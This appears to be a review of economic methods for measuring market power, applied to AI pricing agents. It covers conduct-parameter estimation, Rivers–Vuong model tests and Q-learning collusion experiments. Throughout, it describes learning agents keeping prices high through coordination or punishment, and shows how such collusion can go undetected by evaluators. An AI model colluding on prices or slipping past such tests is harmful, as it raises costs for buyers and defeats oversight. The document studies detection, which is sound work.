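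Kim and Knittel had hourly cost data for California's wholesale electricity market from 1998 to 2000. Engineers know how much fuel each gas-fired power station needs, so most of its marginal cost can be calculated from gas prices. In 45 per cent of hours the price was below the calculated cost, probably because stopping and restarting a station is expensive. Kim and Knittel treated the margin as zero in those hours. The direct θ was about 0.07, equivalent to 14 Cournot sellers, although only five companies of similar size could raise prices.

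Consumers paid fixed retail prices, so their demand did not respond to the wholesale price. Instead, other producers limited the five companies by supplying more when the price rose. Kim and Knittel described this response with three formulas. The direct θ was almost the same under all three, but the estimated θ ranged from 0.06 to 0.23. A researcher without cost data could not have known which estimate to believe.

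The table compares these results. Matsumura and Otani (2023) list the sample sizes for whiskey and British electricity in *Challenges in Statistically Rejecting the Perfect Competition Hypothesis Using Imperfect Competition Data*.

| Market and form of demand | Observations | Direct θ | Estimated θ (standard error) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sugar, linear | 97 | 0.107 | 0.038 (0.024) | −0.01 to 0.09 |
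| US whiskey, linear | 38 | 0.086 | 0.173 (0.046) | 0.08 to 0.26 |
| British electricity, linear | 25,639 | 0.052 | 0.012 (0.044) | −0.07 to 0.10 |
| California electricity, linear | 21,214 | 0.070 | 0.063 (0.013) | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| California electricity, linear-log | 21,214 | 0.071 | 0.162 (0.019) | 0.12 to 0.20 |
| California electricity, log-log | 21,214 | 0.073 | 0.226 (0.019) | 0.19 to 0.26 |

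Kim and Knittel say that the direct value for whiskey is outside the interval, but it is just inside according to the figures they report. Every interval correctly excludes monopoly, and no estimate in the table is wrong by more than about 0.15. An error of that size is small for judging whether the sellers formed a full cartel, but it is twice the true θ in California.

The linear model's success in California looks like luck. It estimated a marginal cost of about $15 when the true figure was $20, and about $140 when it was $100. When Kim and Knittel kept only the hours in which price exceeded cost, the direct θ rose to about 0.13 but the linear estimate fell to 0.04, making the linear model the least accurate of the three. In a revised version published in 2006, they still concluded that the method measures margins poorly. Matsumura and Otani report that the estimates in that version range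 from 0.12 to 0.23, all well above the direct value.

The method also failed to track changes over time in California. Under the linear model, the estimated θ was −0.04 in 1998, 0.02 in 1999 and 0.06 in 2000, as if the companies had begun to exploit their market power in 2000. The direct θ hardly changed: it was 0.065 in 1998 and 0.071 in both 1999 and 2000. Margins doubled in 2000 because other producers' supply had become much less responsive to price, but a regulator using the estimates would have wrongly attributed the increase to a change in conduct.

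### How often a test detects market power

Researchers often test whether they can reject perfect competition, meaning a θ of zero. Several studies of concentrated industries, including sugar and British electricity, could not reject it. Matsumura and Otani investigated how often tests should fail to reject it when the true θ is above zero.

A standard test rejects perfect competition if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. The probability of rejecting it when it is false is called the test's power, and is approximately

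1 − Φ(1.96 − θ√T/√V),

where T is the number of markets or periods observed, V measures how noisy the estimator is, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Because θ is multiplied by the square root of T, a θ of 0.1 takes a hundred times as many observations to detect as a θ of 1, if V is the same.

Matsumura and Otani then simulated Cournot sellers and measured the test's power, meaning how often it correctly rejected perfect competition. With five sellers and 1,000 observations, power stayed below the usual target of 80 per cent however strongly demand rotated. With 20 sellers, it reached only about 70 per cent even in very large samples. More efficient instruments made almost no difference. Failing to reject perfect competition among many AI agents is therefore very little evidence that they are competing perfectly.

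From these simulations, Matsumura and Otani conclude that small samples rather than flaws in the method explain why studies such as Genesove and Mullin's fail to reject perfect competition. Their own formula suggests that this explanation is wrong for sugar. With a standard error of 0.024 and a true θ of 0.107, a test using an unbiased estimator would have rejected perfect competition about 99 per cent of the time. The actual test failed to reject it because the estimate of θ was too low. For British electricity, the same calculation gives a power of about 22 per cent, so noise is enough to explain the failure to reject. But Wolfram had more than 25,000 observations, so a large sample does not guarantee a precise estimate.

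Matsumura and Otani also say that Genesove and Mullin mishandled the product of quantity and the variable that rotates demand. This is hard to reconcile with Genesove and Mullin's published article, because its pricing equation contains no quantity, and the calculation from the 8-cent price rise gives almost the same estimate.

### Collusion in the laboratory

None of these industries had prices close to the monopoly level. In *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition*, Salz and Vespa (2019) paid students to play a market game in which collusion could be very profitable. They tested the related risk that a researcher who assumes no collusion will make bad predictions, but they did not estimate θ.

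The students played in pairs for many rounds. When both were in the market, each chose a low or a high output. In one version, they earned 85 points each if both chose low and 50 each if both chose high. If they chose differently, the one with high output earned 110 and the other 25. Each student then saw a randomly drawn payment for leaving or fee for entering, and decided whether to be in the market in the next round.

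Salz and Vespa analysed the results as if they could see only which sellers entered and left the market. They assumed a Markov perfect equilibrium, which rules out collusion in this game. They estimated from this how profitable the market was, how much a rival's high output reduced a seller's profit, and how much it cost to enter. They then used the estimates to predict behaviour in a market with higher or lower profitability, and compared the predictions with the behaviour of other students who had played in that market.

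Colluding sellers have less reason to leave, so an outsider who ignores collusion will underestimate how much rivals harm each other. In simulations of the version above, full collusion could lower the estimate to 0.25, when the true value was 0.60. To isolate this effect, Salz and Vespa ran control sessions in which students chose only whether to enter or leave, and received the competitive payoff whenever both were in the market. Collusion could not have caused any errors in these sessions.

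Where collusion was sustainable in theory, about half the students tried it in the first round, but only about a quarter had a partner who did the same. Most collusion soon broke down, and successful collusion accounted for about 12 per cent of all choices. In the worst case, bias in the estimated harm from rivals made the predicted value of a firm wrong by 24 per cent, compared with 9 per cent in the control sessions. In every comparison, collusion added at most a third of the error that full collusion would have caused.

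Salz and Vespa call the errors due to collusion modest, but when they used all their estimates, the predicted value of a firm was wrong by at least 38 per cent in every comparison, with or without the opportunity to collude. The main reason was inertia, meaning that students stayed in or out of the market more often than the theory predicts.

The errors from collusion were small because the students were bad at sustaining it. AI agents that sustained it for longer would bring the error closer to the maximum. An evaluator could run the same experiment with AI agents, using the control sessions to separate the effects of collusion from those of habits such as repeating the last action.

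### Accuracy at high θ

The average direct θ in the four industries was between 0.05 and 0.11. Even in 1893, the sugar industry's least competitive year, it was 0.29. Evaluators of AI agents most need accurate estimates when θ is close to 1, and these studies provide almost no evidence about that range.

Low-θ industries are also an easy test because the price implied by a low θ barely depends on the choice of demand curve. Genesove and Mullin tried four shapes of demand curve that fitted their data about equally well. At average costs in the canning season, a θ of 0.10 implies a price between $4.24 and $4.26 whichever curve they use. A θ of 1 implies $5.90 with one curve and about $39 with another. Data from a working cartel would show how buyers behave at high prices, which would narrow this gap, but the researcher would still have to guess how the demand curve bends.

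These industries also could not settle the dispute over repeated interaction, because their θ was low and, as Genesove and Mullin note, Corts expects the method to perform badly only when θ is large. Matsumura and Otani recovered a higher θ of 0.5 in simulations, but their simulated sellers followed exactly the one-round equation that the method assumes.

A more informative test would use agents that reach high prices through repeated play in a market with known costs. For now, an evaluator who gets an estimate near zero cannot tell whether the agents' true θ is low, as it was for the sugar refiners (0.10), or high, as it is for the two agents who hold their price at 46 (0.67).

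## Testing one model of behaviour against another

In the menu approach, an evaluator compares several complete models of behaviour to see which fits the data best, instead of estimating θ as a free number. *Advances in Testing for the Nature of Competition* (Sinkinson, 2023) traces this approach to Nevo's work around 2000.

### The costs each model implies

Suppose demand in the example market rises from P = 100 − Q to P = 120 − Q. The price goes from 55 to 65 and sales from 45 to 55 units. The evaluator knows the demand curve but doesn't know marginal cost, except that it doesn't vary with output. Each model implies a markup, and subtracting that markup from the price gives the marginal cost the sellers must have if the model is true.

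| Model | Markup before | Markup after | Implied cost before | Implied cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect competition | 0 | 0 | 55 | 65 |
| Cournot, two sellers | 22.5 | 27.5 | 32.5 | 37.5 |
| Joint profit maximisation | 45 | 55 | 10 | 10 |

Buyers' willingness to pay has gone up, which is no reason for the sellers' costs to change. The first two models fit only if costs happened to rise at the same time, while joint profit maximisation doesn't require that coincidence.

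Real costs fluctuate, so the evaluator can't expect implied cost to stay constant. Berry and Haile's general condition, published in 2014, is that under the true model, the part of implied marginal cost that observable cost factors don't explain is unrelated to any valid instrument. Besides the demand rotations in Bresnahan's paper, valid instruments include shifts of demand, rivals' costs, the number of rivals and the features of their products. However, the evaluator still needs a rotation if marginal cost may rise with output.

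### The Rivers–Vuong test

With noisy data, every model's implied costs will be at least slightly correlated with the instruments, so the evaluator needs a rule for deciding when one model is clearly better. Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues (2024), in *Testing firm conduct*, recommend a test that Rivers and Vuong published in 2002, and they work out when it is reliable. It proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate demand, and use it to calculate the markup that each model implies for every product in every market.
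2. Subtract the markup from the price to get implied cost, and remove the part that observable cost factors explain.
3. Measure how strongly the remainder moves with the instruments. This is the model's lack of fit, Q, which is zero for the true model apart from sampling noise.
4. Divide the difference in lack of fit by its standard error.

The result is

T = √n(Q₁ − Q₂)/σ,

where n is the number of observations and σ/√n is the standard error. The starting hypothesis is that both models fit equally well. If T is below −1.96, the evaluator prefers model 1, and if T is above 1.96, model 2. Anything in between leaves the choice open.

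Suppose the evaluator of the market above considers only Cournot and perfect competition. Demand is high half the time and low half the time, so implied cost is 2.5 above or below its average under Cournot, and 5 above or below it under perfect competition. With a single instrument like this one, Q is the square of that deviation, so it is 6.25 for Cournot and 25 for perfect competition. If the standard error of the difference is 5, T is −3.75, and the evaluator chooses Cournot even though the sellers are behaving as a cartel.

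### When every model is wrong

The test went wrong here because the true model was not among the candidates. A different kind of test, commonly used by economists in its Anderson-Rubin version, tests separately whether each model's lack of fit is zero. Given enough data, it would reject both Cournot and perfect competition, showing that neither is the true model.

Testing in isolation has the opposite weakness, because it also rejects models that are nearly right. Suppose the evaluator adds joint profit maximisation to the candidate models, but estimates the slope of demand as −0.9 when it is really −1. Implied cost now rises from 14.5 to 15.5 under joint profit maximisation and from 34.75 to 40.25 under Cournot. Neither is constant, so in a large sample the isolated tests reject both models. Q is 0.25 under joint profit maximisation and 7.56 under Cournot, so the Rivers–Vuong test correctly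 picks joint profit maximisation.

Duarte and colleagues liken selecting between models to the legal standard of a preponderance of the evidence, and testing a model in isolation to deciding whether the data refute it beyond reasonable doubt. They argue that the second standard is unrealistic because demand estimates are never exactly right, so more data only makes it more likely that every model will be rejected.

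A large enough error can make the comparison favour the wrong model. If the evaluator had estimated the slope as −1.5, Cournot would have fitted the cartel's prices better than joint profit maximisation. An evaluator should therefore report how poorly the better-fitting model fits, as well as the comparison. If that model's implied costs still vary widely with demand, it is probably not the true model.

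### Weak instruments

The Rivers–Vuong test can also fail when the instruments barely affect the markups, or affect them in the same way under every model. The difference in fit and its standard error then both approach zero, so their ratio no longer follows the normal distribution that the 1.96 threshold is based on. This failure is called degeneracy, and Duarte and colleagues show that it occurs exactly when the instruments cannot refute either model.

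One example is a firm that charges the same price in many local markets. A change in a rival's cost in one town hardly affects that price, so a researcher may learn almost nothing about conduct from thousands of such changes. An AI agent that sets a single national price would create the same problem.

Weak instruments can make the test favour one model too often when both fit equally well. The test is designed to make this mistake 5 per cent of the time. With two to nine instruments, the true rate never exceeds 7.5 per cent, and the greater danger is low power. The rate can be higher with one instrument or with ten or more, and it reached about 15 per cent in simulations with one weak instrument.

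Duarte and colleagues therefore propose reporting an F-statistic next to T as a diagnostic. It is calculated from two regressions, one of each model's implied costs on the instruments, and it is small if neither model's implied costs respond to them. The required value depends on the number of instruments and on how the two models' errors are related. In one case with two instruments, F must exceed 6.6 for the evaluator to be confident that the test would detect a difference at least half the time under the best conditions, and 10.7 for at least 95 per cent of the time. When F is too low, a T near zero doesn't mean that the models fit equally well.

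They applied the method to American yogurt sales in 2010, using 205,123 observations from 1,309 shops, to compare five models of how manufacturers and supermarkets set retail prices. They ruled out one model, collusion among manufacturers, without testing it, because it implied a negative marginal cost for 32 per cent of observations. They tested the other four separately with four sets of instruments, each time dropping the worst-fitting model repeatedly until the test could no longer distinguish between the remaining models.

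| Source of the instruments | Number of instruments | F for the various pairs of models | Models remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of own and rival products | 2 | 100 to 205 | Manufacturers set retail prices |
| Local income and age | 3 | 31 to 53 | Manufacturers set retail prices |
| Rivals' transport costs | 1 | 6 to 107 | Three of the four |
| Similarity of competing products | 5 | 1.8 to 6.2 | All four |

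A researcher who used only the last set of instruments could not have told the four models apart, and without F might have concluded that they were equally good. Testing each model in isolation didn't help either, because even with the first set of instruments those tests rejected all four, with statistics of 315 to 575 against a threshold of 6.

Duarte and colleagues advise against pooling the instruments, because weak instruments dilute strong ones and pooling can hide disagreement. If one strong set favours the first model and another favours the second, both models are probably wrong. The strong sets agreed for yogurt, but Villas-Boas had reached a different conclusion in 2007, that supermarkets set the retail prices. The choice of data and test can therefore matter even in a well-studied industry.

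### Pass-through as the source of power

F shows after the fact whether the instruments were strong enough. *Learning Firm Conduct* (Dearing, Magnolfi and colleagues, 2024) explains how to choose them beforehand. It shows that the test's power comes largely from differences between the models in pass-through, the share of a cost change that sellers pass on. If two models imply the same pass-through, many instruments cannot distinguish them, however large the sample.

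Rivals' costs can distinguish some models of behaviour but not others. Under "Keystone" pricing, an old retail rule, a seller charges twice its marginal cost and ignores its rivals, so a rise in a rival's cost leaves its price unchanged. With logit demand, a Cournot seller's price doesn't respond to a rival's cost either, so rivals' costs can't distinguish the two models. A Bertrand seller would raise its price because its rival has become more expensive, so rivals' costs do distinguish Keystone from Bertrand.

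Dearing and colleagues confirmed this in simulated markets where every seller used the Keystone rule. When they tested Cournot against Keystone using rivals' costs, T was zero, even with 319,719 observations. When they used the features of each seller's own product and its rivals' products instead, T was 40.8 in favour of Keystone.

Their main application is the legal marijuana market in Washington State between 2014 and 2017. Local and state taxes varied, and the data include the wholesale price that each shop paid. With the taxes as instruments, the test strongly favoured Keystone over Bertrand pricing (T = 13.4). Three other sets of instruments gave the same result.

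The wholesale prices provide a rare check on the result. They should make up most of a shop's marginal cost, and on average they were 98 per cent of the cost that Keystone implied but only 65 per cent of the cost that Bertrand implied. The average margin was half the retail price under Keystone and 22 per cent under Bertrand. A simple rule, without any coordination, had therefore produced much higher margins than one-round competition would explain. A test that compared only competition and collusion could not have found this explanation.

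### Models that are close together

*Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-To-Eat Cereal Industry* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2021) uses a similar test to investigate a suspected cause of weak competition. Large investment funds own shares in several rival cereal makers, so managers who serve their shareholders might put some weight on rivals' profits. The paper calculates these profit weights, κ, from shareholdings instead of estimating them from prices. If managers fully followed the weights, prices would be 5.4 per cent higher than if each firm maximised its own profit, about half the increase expected if the four largest firms became a monopoly.

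The test favoured ordinary profit maximisation over common ownership, monopoly and perfect competition, but this result depended on flexible statistical methods. When Backus and colleagues assumed straight-line relationships, the result changed with the instruments, and with one set the test slightly favoured perfect competition. They then used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to predict from the instruments how far the markups of the two models being compared would differ in each market. With this prediction as the single instrument, the test favoured ordinary profit maximisation over every alternative for all four sources of variation.

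They also tested how much of the common-ownership incentive the data could rule out. They could reject the model at 30 per cent of the full weights, where T was between −2.7 and −3.5, but not at 20 per cent, where T was between −0.9 and −1.6. At low weights, the two models' markups become almost identical and the test approaches degeneracy. A test that favours competition between AI agents may likewise fail to rule out mild coordination, so an evaluator should report the smallest profit weight the data can reject.

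### A test without a demand model

All the tests so far require an estimate of demand, which takes a lot of work and can be wrong. Hong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *An Instrumental Variables Approach to Testing Firm Conduct*, avoid this step by looking at how prices respond to the features of other products.

In one example, Volkswagen sells two SUVs, the Atlas and the Tiguan, and Toyota sells the Highlander. If Volkswagen improves the Tiguan, it also raises the price of the Atlas, because some buyers put off by the higher price will switch to the Tiguan and Volkswagen will keep their business. If Toyota improves the Highlander, Volkswagen cuts the price of the Atlas if the two companies compete and raises it if they collude fully. For small improvements, the Atlas price changes at a rate of 0.124 per unit of Tiguan quality. The rate per unit of Highlander quality is −0.037 under competition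 and 0.125 under full collusion.

The test compares two regressions of price on product features. The first includes the features of each seller's own products, and the second adds the features of its suspected partners' products. A Rivers–Vuong statistic shows which regression predicts prices better. If the second does, the suspects are probably colluding.

Hong and colleagues simulated 500 data sets for each of many market conditions, varying the concentration of the market, the share of firms colluding and the weight that colluders put on one another's profits. Their test detected collusion at least as well as the existing method, even with data from only a few markets. They also applied it to two South Korean industries. In the car industry, brands with the same parent company priced jointly, but the test rejected wider collusion. In the instant noodle industry, it found no collusion,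 although the country's competition authority had suspected it. The noodle result is consistent with court rulings and earlier research.

The simulated colluders maximised a weighted sum of profits in a single round, so the results don't show how well the test detects collusion that depends on threats. Weak coordination is also hard to detect. When colluders gave their partners' profits a weight of 0.2, they still cut the prices of some products after a partner improved a close substitute, as competitors would. The test works only on products whose features vary, so it can't be used on agents selling an identical good. Hong and colleagues present the test as a preliminary diagnosis, to be followed by a full comparison of models.

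### A free parameter or a menu

Supporters of estimation can point to the cartel that the evaluator mistook for Cournot competitors. In those data, price and output both rose by 10 and the slope of demand was −1, so estimating θ would have given the correct value, 1. Estimating θ as a free parameter can therefore show that the correct model is one the evaluator did not consider.

The estimate of θ can also take values that correspond to no model. If the slope were misestimated as −0.9, the estimate would be 1.11, which is above the value for full collusion. With a slope of −4/3, it would be 0.75, halfway between Cournot and joint profit maximisation, and the two models would fit equally badly under the Rivers–Vuong test. In a market with one product and one instrument, the test picks the model whose θ is closest to the estimate. It therefore extracts no more information from the data than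 the estimate does, but it gives the evaluator an answer with a definite meaning.

Testing has a larger advantage over estimation when products differ, because estimating every profit weight takes many instruments, while comparing two fully specified sets of weights may need only one strong instrument. In 2022, Magnolfi and Sullivan compared testing with estimation in settings where the markup depends on a parameter such as κ.

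A specified model can also predict what happens in a new situation. Suppose an evaluator finds a price of 40 and a θ of 0.5 in the example market, and a third agent is about to enter. If the agents are Cournot competitors, θ will fall to one third and the price to 32.50. If the evaluator instead assumes that θ stays at 0.5, the predicted price remains 40. The evaluator cannot choose between these predictions from the estimate alone.

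Dearing and colleagues used their preferred model to predict how much revenue Washington would collect at tax rates it had never tried. Under Keystone pricing, revenue would peak at a rate of 38 per cent, close to the 37 per cent the state had adopted. Such predictions are only as good as the models being compared, and they acknowledge that marginal-cost pricing would have given the same revenue-maximising rate.

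### A menu for AI agents

The three standard models (perfect competition, Cournot and joint profit maximisation) are too few for testing AI agents. For the two agents that hold their price at 46, perfect competition implies a constant cost of 46. It therefore fits perfectly and the test selects it, which matches the earlier estimate of zero for θ.

The menu should therefore include simple rules, such as a fixed price or a fixed multiple of cost. The evaluator also needs an instrument that distinguishes these rules from competition. Suppose the agents start at a price of 55 and sales of 45. The table shows what each model predicts if demand rises by 20, or if a marketplace instead charges sellers a new fee of 6 per unit.

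| Model | Marginal cost implied at the start | Price after the rise in demand | Price after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect competition | 55 | 55 | 61 |
| Cournot, two sellers | 32.50 | 61.67 | 59 |
| Joint profit maximisation | 10 | 65 | 58 |
| Twice marginal cost | 27.50 | 55 | 67 |
| Fixed price | Unknown | 55 | 55 |

Three of the five models make the same prediction for the rise in demand, but all five predict different prices for the fee. The fee has to be flat, because a commission of 10 per cent of the price would lead both perfect competitors and agents charging twice their cost to raise the price to 61.11. The agents must also know about the fee, since an agent whose instructions omit it would appear to have a fixed price.

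The evaluator can't use the Rivers–Vuong test to detect a fixed price, because the test requires working out the cost from the price, and a fixed price doesn't depend on cost. Dearing and colleagues exclude such cases from their theory. The evaluator has to look for a fixed price separately, with the cost check described earlier.

The candidate models should also reflect how learning agents reach high prices. They should include a model in which each agent ignores its rivals when it estimates demand, and one in which the temptation to cheat limits collusion, as in Rotemberg and Saloner's theory. That theory is a family of models, because each version needs its own assumptions about the agents' patience and the punishment for undercutting. Leaving out the right version can again make a cartel look competitive.

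The menu of models must also specify which agents are coordinating. Five agents can form 26 different groups of two or more. An evaluator who tests all of them will sometimes find a good fit by chance. The testing procedure should therefore account for the number of comparisons, as Duarte and colleagues did with yogurt data.

If an evaluator can run a copy of the deployed AI agent, they can put it in simulated markets with known costs, record how its price responds to costs, demand and rivals' prices, and use that record as one of the models to test. Economists studying human firms could not do this. The copy would need the same instructions, data and price history as the original, because a change in any of them might change how it sets prices.

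## Experiments with learning algorithms

Researchers can calculate the level of coordination in a simulation, so the dispute is about its cause. Since 2020, economists have argued over whether learning agents keep prices high through threats of retaliation, as many definitions of collusion require, or because they fail to find more profitable prices.

### How the agents learn

Much of the argument concerns one experiment, which Calvano and colleagues published in 2020. Two Q-learners set prices simultaneously, round after round. Each keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the two could have charged in the previous round and a column for every price it could charge now. With fifteen possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries. The entry Q(s, p) estimates the agent's future profit if it charges p after the pair of prices s. Profit in each round counts for δ times as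 much as profit in the round before.

After each round, the agent revises a single entry:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × (profit + δ × highest entry in the next row).

In the main experiment, the learning rate, α, is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. If the old entry is 5, the agent earns 0.32, and the highest entry in the next row is 6, then the term in brackets is 6.02 and the new entry is 5.15.

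An agent either charges the price with the highest entry in its current row or, to learn about other prices, picks one at random. The probability of a random pick starts at 100 per cent and shrinks by a constant proportion each round, reaching 67 per cent after 100,000 rounds and 2 per cent after a million.

Buyers follow logit demand. If the agents charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

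The 2 is the quality of each product, the 0.25 reflects how different the products seem to buyers, and the 1 represents the option of buying nothing.

No theorem guarantees that two Q-learners will converge, because each agent's best price changes as the other learns. Calvano and colleagues therefore end a run when neither agent's preferred price has changed in any row of its Q-table for 100,000 consecutive rounds. Nearly all runs met this condition, taking between 400,000 and several million rounds.

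### The prices they reached

Calvano and colleagues ran 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration 1,000 times each. The average profit gain, Δ, was between 0.70 and 0.90 across these combinations. The table shows how Δ changed with the market. The settings are those of the main experiment unless stated otherwise.

| Market | Average Δ |
|---|---|
| Two sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
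| Three sellers, more exploration and slower learning | about 0.75 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| Two sellers, δ = 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Two sellers, 100 possible prices | 0.70 |
| Two sellers, moderate random changes in demand | 0.80 |
| Two sellers, larger random changes in demand | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, published in October 2026, repeated the two-seller experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents and again found high prices. The average price was 1.775, which corresponds to a price gain of 0.67, a Δ of 0.86, a profit weight κ of 0.63 and a θ of 0.52.

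Calvano and colleagues took the low Δ of impatient agents as a sign that the patient ones were colluding, since future punishment cannot deter an agent that hardly values the future. The impatient agents' Δ of 0.16 is close to the 0.12 that the price grid alone can produce. Agents with no memory of past prices also earned only slightly more than the grid could explain.

The evidence on patience is harder to interpret than it seems, because δ also appears in the learning rule. Calvano and colleagues note that lowering δ gives new information more weight, which can disrupt learning. They use this to explain why Δ rises slightly when δ falls below 0.35. The same effect could also explain part of the fall in Δ as δ decreases toward 0.35.

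### Forced price cuts

High prices alone do not show that agents have learned to collude. In 2008 Waltman and Kaymak had found that Q-learners setting quantities restricted output even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future, which suggested that they had failed to learn. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested their own agents' strategies with a forced deviation. At the end of a run, they made one agent cut its price for a single round, to the level that would earn it the most in that round. Both agents then followed the rules they had learned.

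When one agent was forced to cut its price, the other usually cut its own in the next round. If both had been charging 1.78, the other agent dropped its price to about 1.54, 13 per cent lower, whether the forced cut had been large or small. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. The agent that had undercut its rival earned 3 to 4 per cent less discounted profit, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

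After a small forced price cut, both agents charged even less in the next round. Calvano and colleagues argued that this would make sense as a punishment but would be hard to explain if prices were merely returning to a stable level.

Klein ran a similar test on two Q-learners that took turns changing their prices. Products were identical, costs were zero, and prices ran from 0 to 1 in six equal steps. After 500,000 rounds, 667 of 1,000 runs had reached an equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark, including 241 at the monopoly price. In those 241 runs, forcing one agent to cut its price set off a price war that left that agent worse off. Klein had selected runs in which neither agent could gain by changing its strategy, so the cut was bound to be unprofitable, and the test could only show how the agents responded to it.

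With 24 price steps instead of six, almost no runs ended in equilibrium, although profits stayed above the competitive benchmark. Prices moved in cycles, with the agents undercutting each other in small steps until one jumped back to a high price. In each run the same agent always made the jump, and its rival earned more by waiting. A measurement taken at the bottom of a cycle would miss most of the agents' market power.

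### What a forced cut can and cannot prove

If one agent is forced to cut its price and the other responds, the other agent's price must depend on past prices. This rules out explanations in which the agents ignore one another. The profit figures also show that one particular deviation is unprofitable. This evidence does not prove that threats sustain the price, because some other deviation might be profitable.

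Suppose two agents can each charge a high or a low price. They earn 10 each if both charge the high price and 5 each if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 17 and the other earns nothing. Agent A always charges the high price. Agent B does too, except in the round after A undercuts it.

If a researcher forces A to cut its price once, A earns 17, then nothing while B retaliates, and then 10 again. A loses 3 over the two rounds, and the price record looks like a punishment followed by forgiveness. But if A charged the low price in every round, it would earn 17 and 5 alternately, an average of 11. A keeps charging the high price only because it never tries charging the low price in every round.

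den Boer and colleagues made this objection in 2022. Using a version of the market with two prices, they showed that strategies that are not collusive can produce the same pattern after a forced cut. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* then tested it with all fifteen prices. A single forced cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. The researchers next held one agent's strategy fixed and calculated the other's best possible plan, which could include any number of price cuts. On average, this plan earned 17.5 per cent more than the agent was earning. Both agents were already playing their best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

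That is hard to reconcile with the 2020 experiment, in which both agents played a best response along the path of play in about half the runs, probably because the two studies checked different things. According to the 2026 paper, the earlier check covered only a change of price in one round, after which the agent returns to its learned strategy. Calvano and colleagues' description is consistent with this, since they solve a system of linear equations, which would become non-linear if the agent could make the best choice in every later round. Training also matters. In five pairs trained until they met Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan was 10.4 per cent, but five pairs are too few to show how much of the gap longer training would close.

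The replication also forced agents to raise their price to the monopoly level. In 960 of 1,024 pairs, the other agent responded by cutting its price, to about 1.51 on average, although nobody had undercut it. Epivent and Lambin had already found such price wars after price rises. This result weakens the argument for punishment based on small forced price cuts, because prices can fall below their starting point after a disturbance that no cartel would want to punish. It does not rule out punishment, since a strategy that punishes every departure from the usual price could still deter cheating.

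The return to high prices also has a simpler explanation. In 89 per cent of the pairs, all 225 states eventually led to the same resting point, so prices would have gone back there after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues found this in 92 per cent of their runs and interpreted it as an ability to restart cooperation. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their starting prices in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 99 per cent for trained pairs. Training shortened the return from 14 rounds to about 5 and made it more likely to end at a high price.

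In another test, the researchers matched each agent with a scripted partner that charged a high price until the agent undercut it, then charged the Nash price permanently. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of the agents had undercut this partner. This shows that the agents had not learned to be deterred by threats in general. However, they had never met such a partner before, so the test is weaker evidence about what happened within the original pairs.

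Q-learners can learn to punish deviations in some settings. The learner in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm (2025)* learned to reward mutual cooperation and punish a deviation for one round. *Learning to Charge More* proves that, under certain conditions, Q-learners' strategies coincide with permanent punishment. Calvano and colleagues never saw permanent punishment in their experiments, and explain that random exploration would soon have triggered it. Researchers therefore need to establish whether threats sustain a high price for each algorithm and market.

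### High prices without threats

In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) tested two agents that could not punish each other, because they had no memory and cared only about profit in the current round. The agents sold identical products at a marginal cost of 2, and buyers bought one unit in total at any price up to 10. The Nash prices were 2.03 and 2.13, but over 100 runs the median price was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. The median corresponds to a Δ of about 0.79, close to the level that Calvano and colleagues attributed to punishment.

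The agents got stuck because each learned only from the price it had charged. In one run, both settled at 8.89 and earned about 3.45 each. Either could have earned nearly twice as much by charging slightly less. But an agent's estimate of what a lower price would earn could be out of date, because the agent had last tried that price when its rival was charging even less. As long as the estimate stayed below 3.45, the agent had no reason to try that price again.

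Asker and colleagues then let the agents calculate what every other price would have earned against the rival's latest price. All 100 runs reached 2.13, after about 105 rounds. Even a little economic knowledge reduced prices far more effectively than random exploration did. An agent that knows demand slopes downwards can infer that it would have sold at least as much at a lower price, and can correct estimates that are too low.

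Without the extra calculations, prices ended above the Nash level less often as the number of sellers rose, from all runs with two sellers to 72 per cent with three, 20 per cent with four and 0.1 per cent with ten.

In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that these agents explored differently. Asker and colleagues' agents began with estimates higher than any profit they could earn. Each price earned less than estimated, so the agents switched to another until one did better than their estimates for the others. Calvano and colleagues call this mechanical exploration, and argue that agents that explore at random learn genuine rather than spurious collusion. The 2020 experiment offers some support, because its short-sighted agents explored at random and earned little more than competitive profits. When Calvano and colleagues gave their agents high initial estimates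 and turned off random exploration, the agents reached almost perfect collusion.

The reply does not fully answer the objection. Asker and colleagues also added random exploration, for twice as long as the original agents had needed to settle, but it had only limited success in lowering prices. When they gave agents memory and a concern for the future, the extra calculations made prices much lower, but prices still stayed above the Nash level. Threats explained part of this gap, but a significant part remained in versions without memory, where threats were impossible.

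Banchio and Mantegazza's *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* offers another explanation, called spontaneous coupling, which also involves agents without memory. In the market with payoffs of 17, 10, 5 and 0, suppose both agents start at the high price. One tries the low price, earns 17 and stays at the low price. The other now earns nothing at the high price, so it soon switches too. Both then earn 5, and their estimates for the low price fall until the high price looks better again. Each agent learns about the low price mostly from rounds in which both agents charged it, so it underestimates the benefit of undercutting alone.

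Banchio and Mantegazza conjectured that memory would greatly increase collusion by making punishment possible. The 2026 replication suggests that agents with enough memory to punish do not necessarily learn to. It tested handwritten punishment rules in tables of the same size as the agents', and the rules worked, but training had not produced anything like them.

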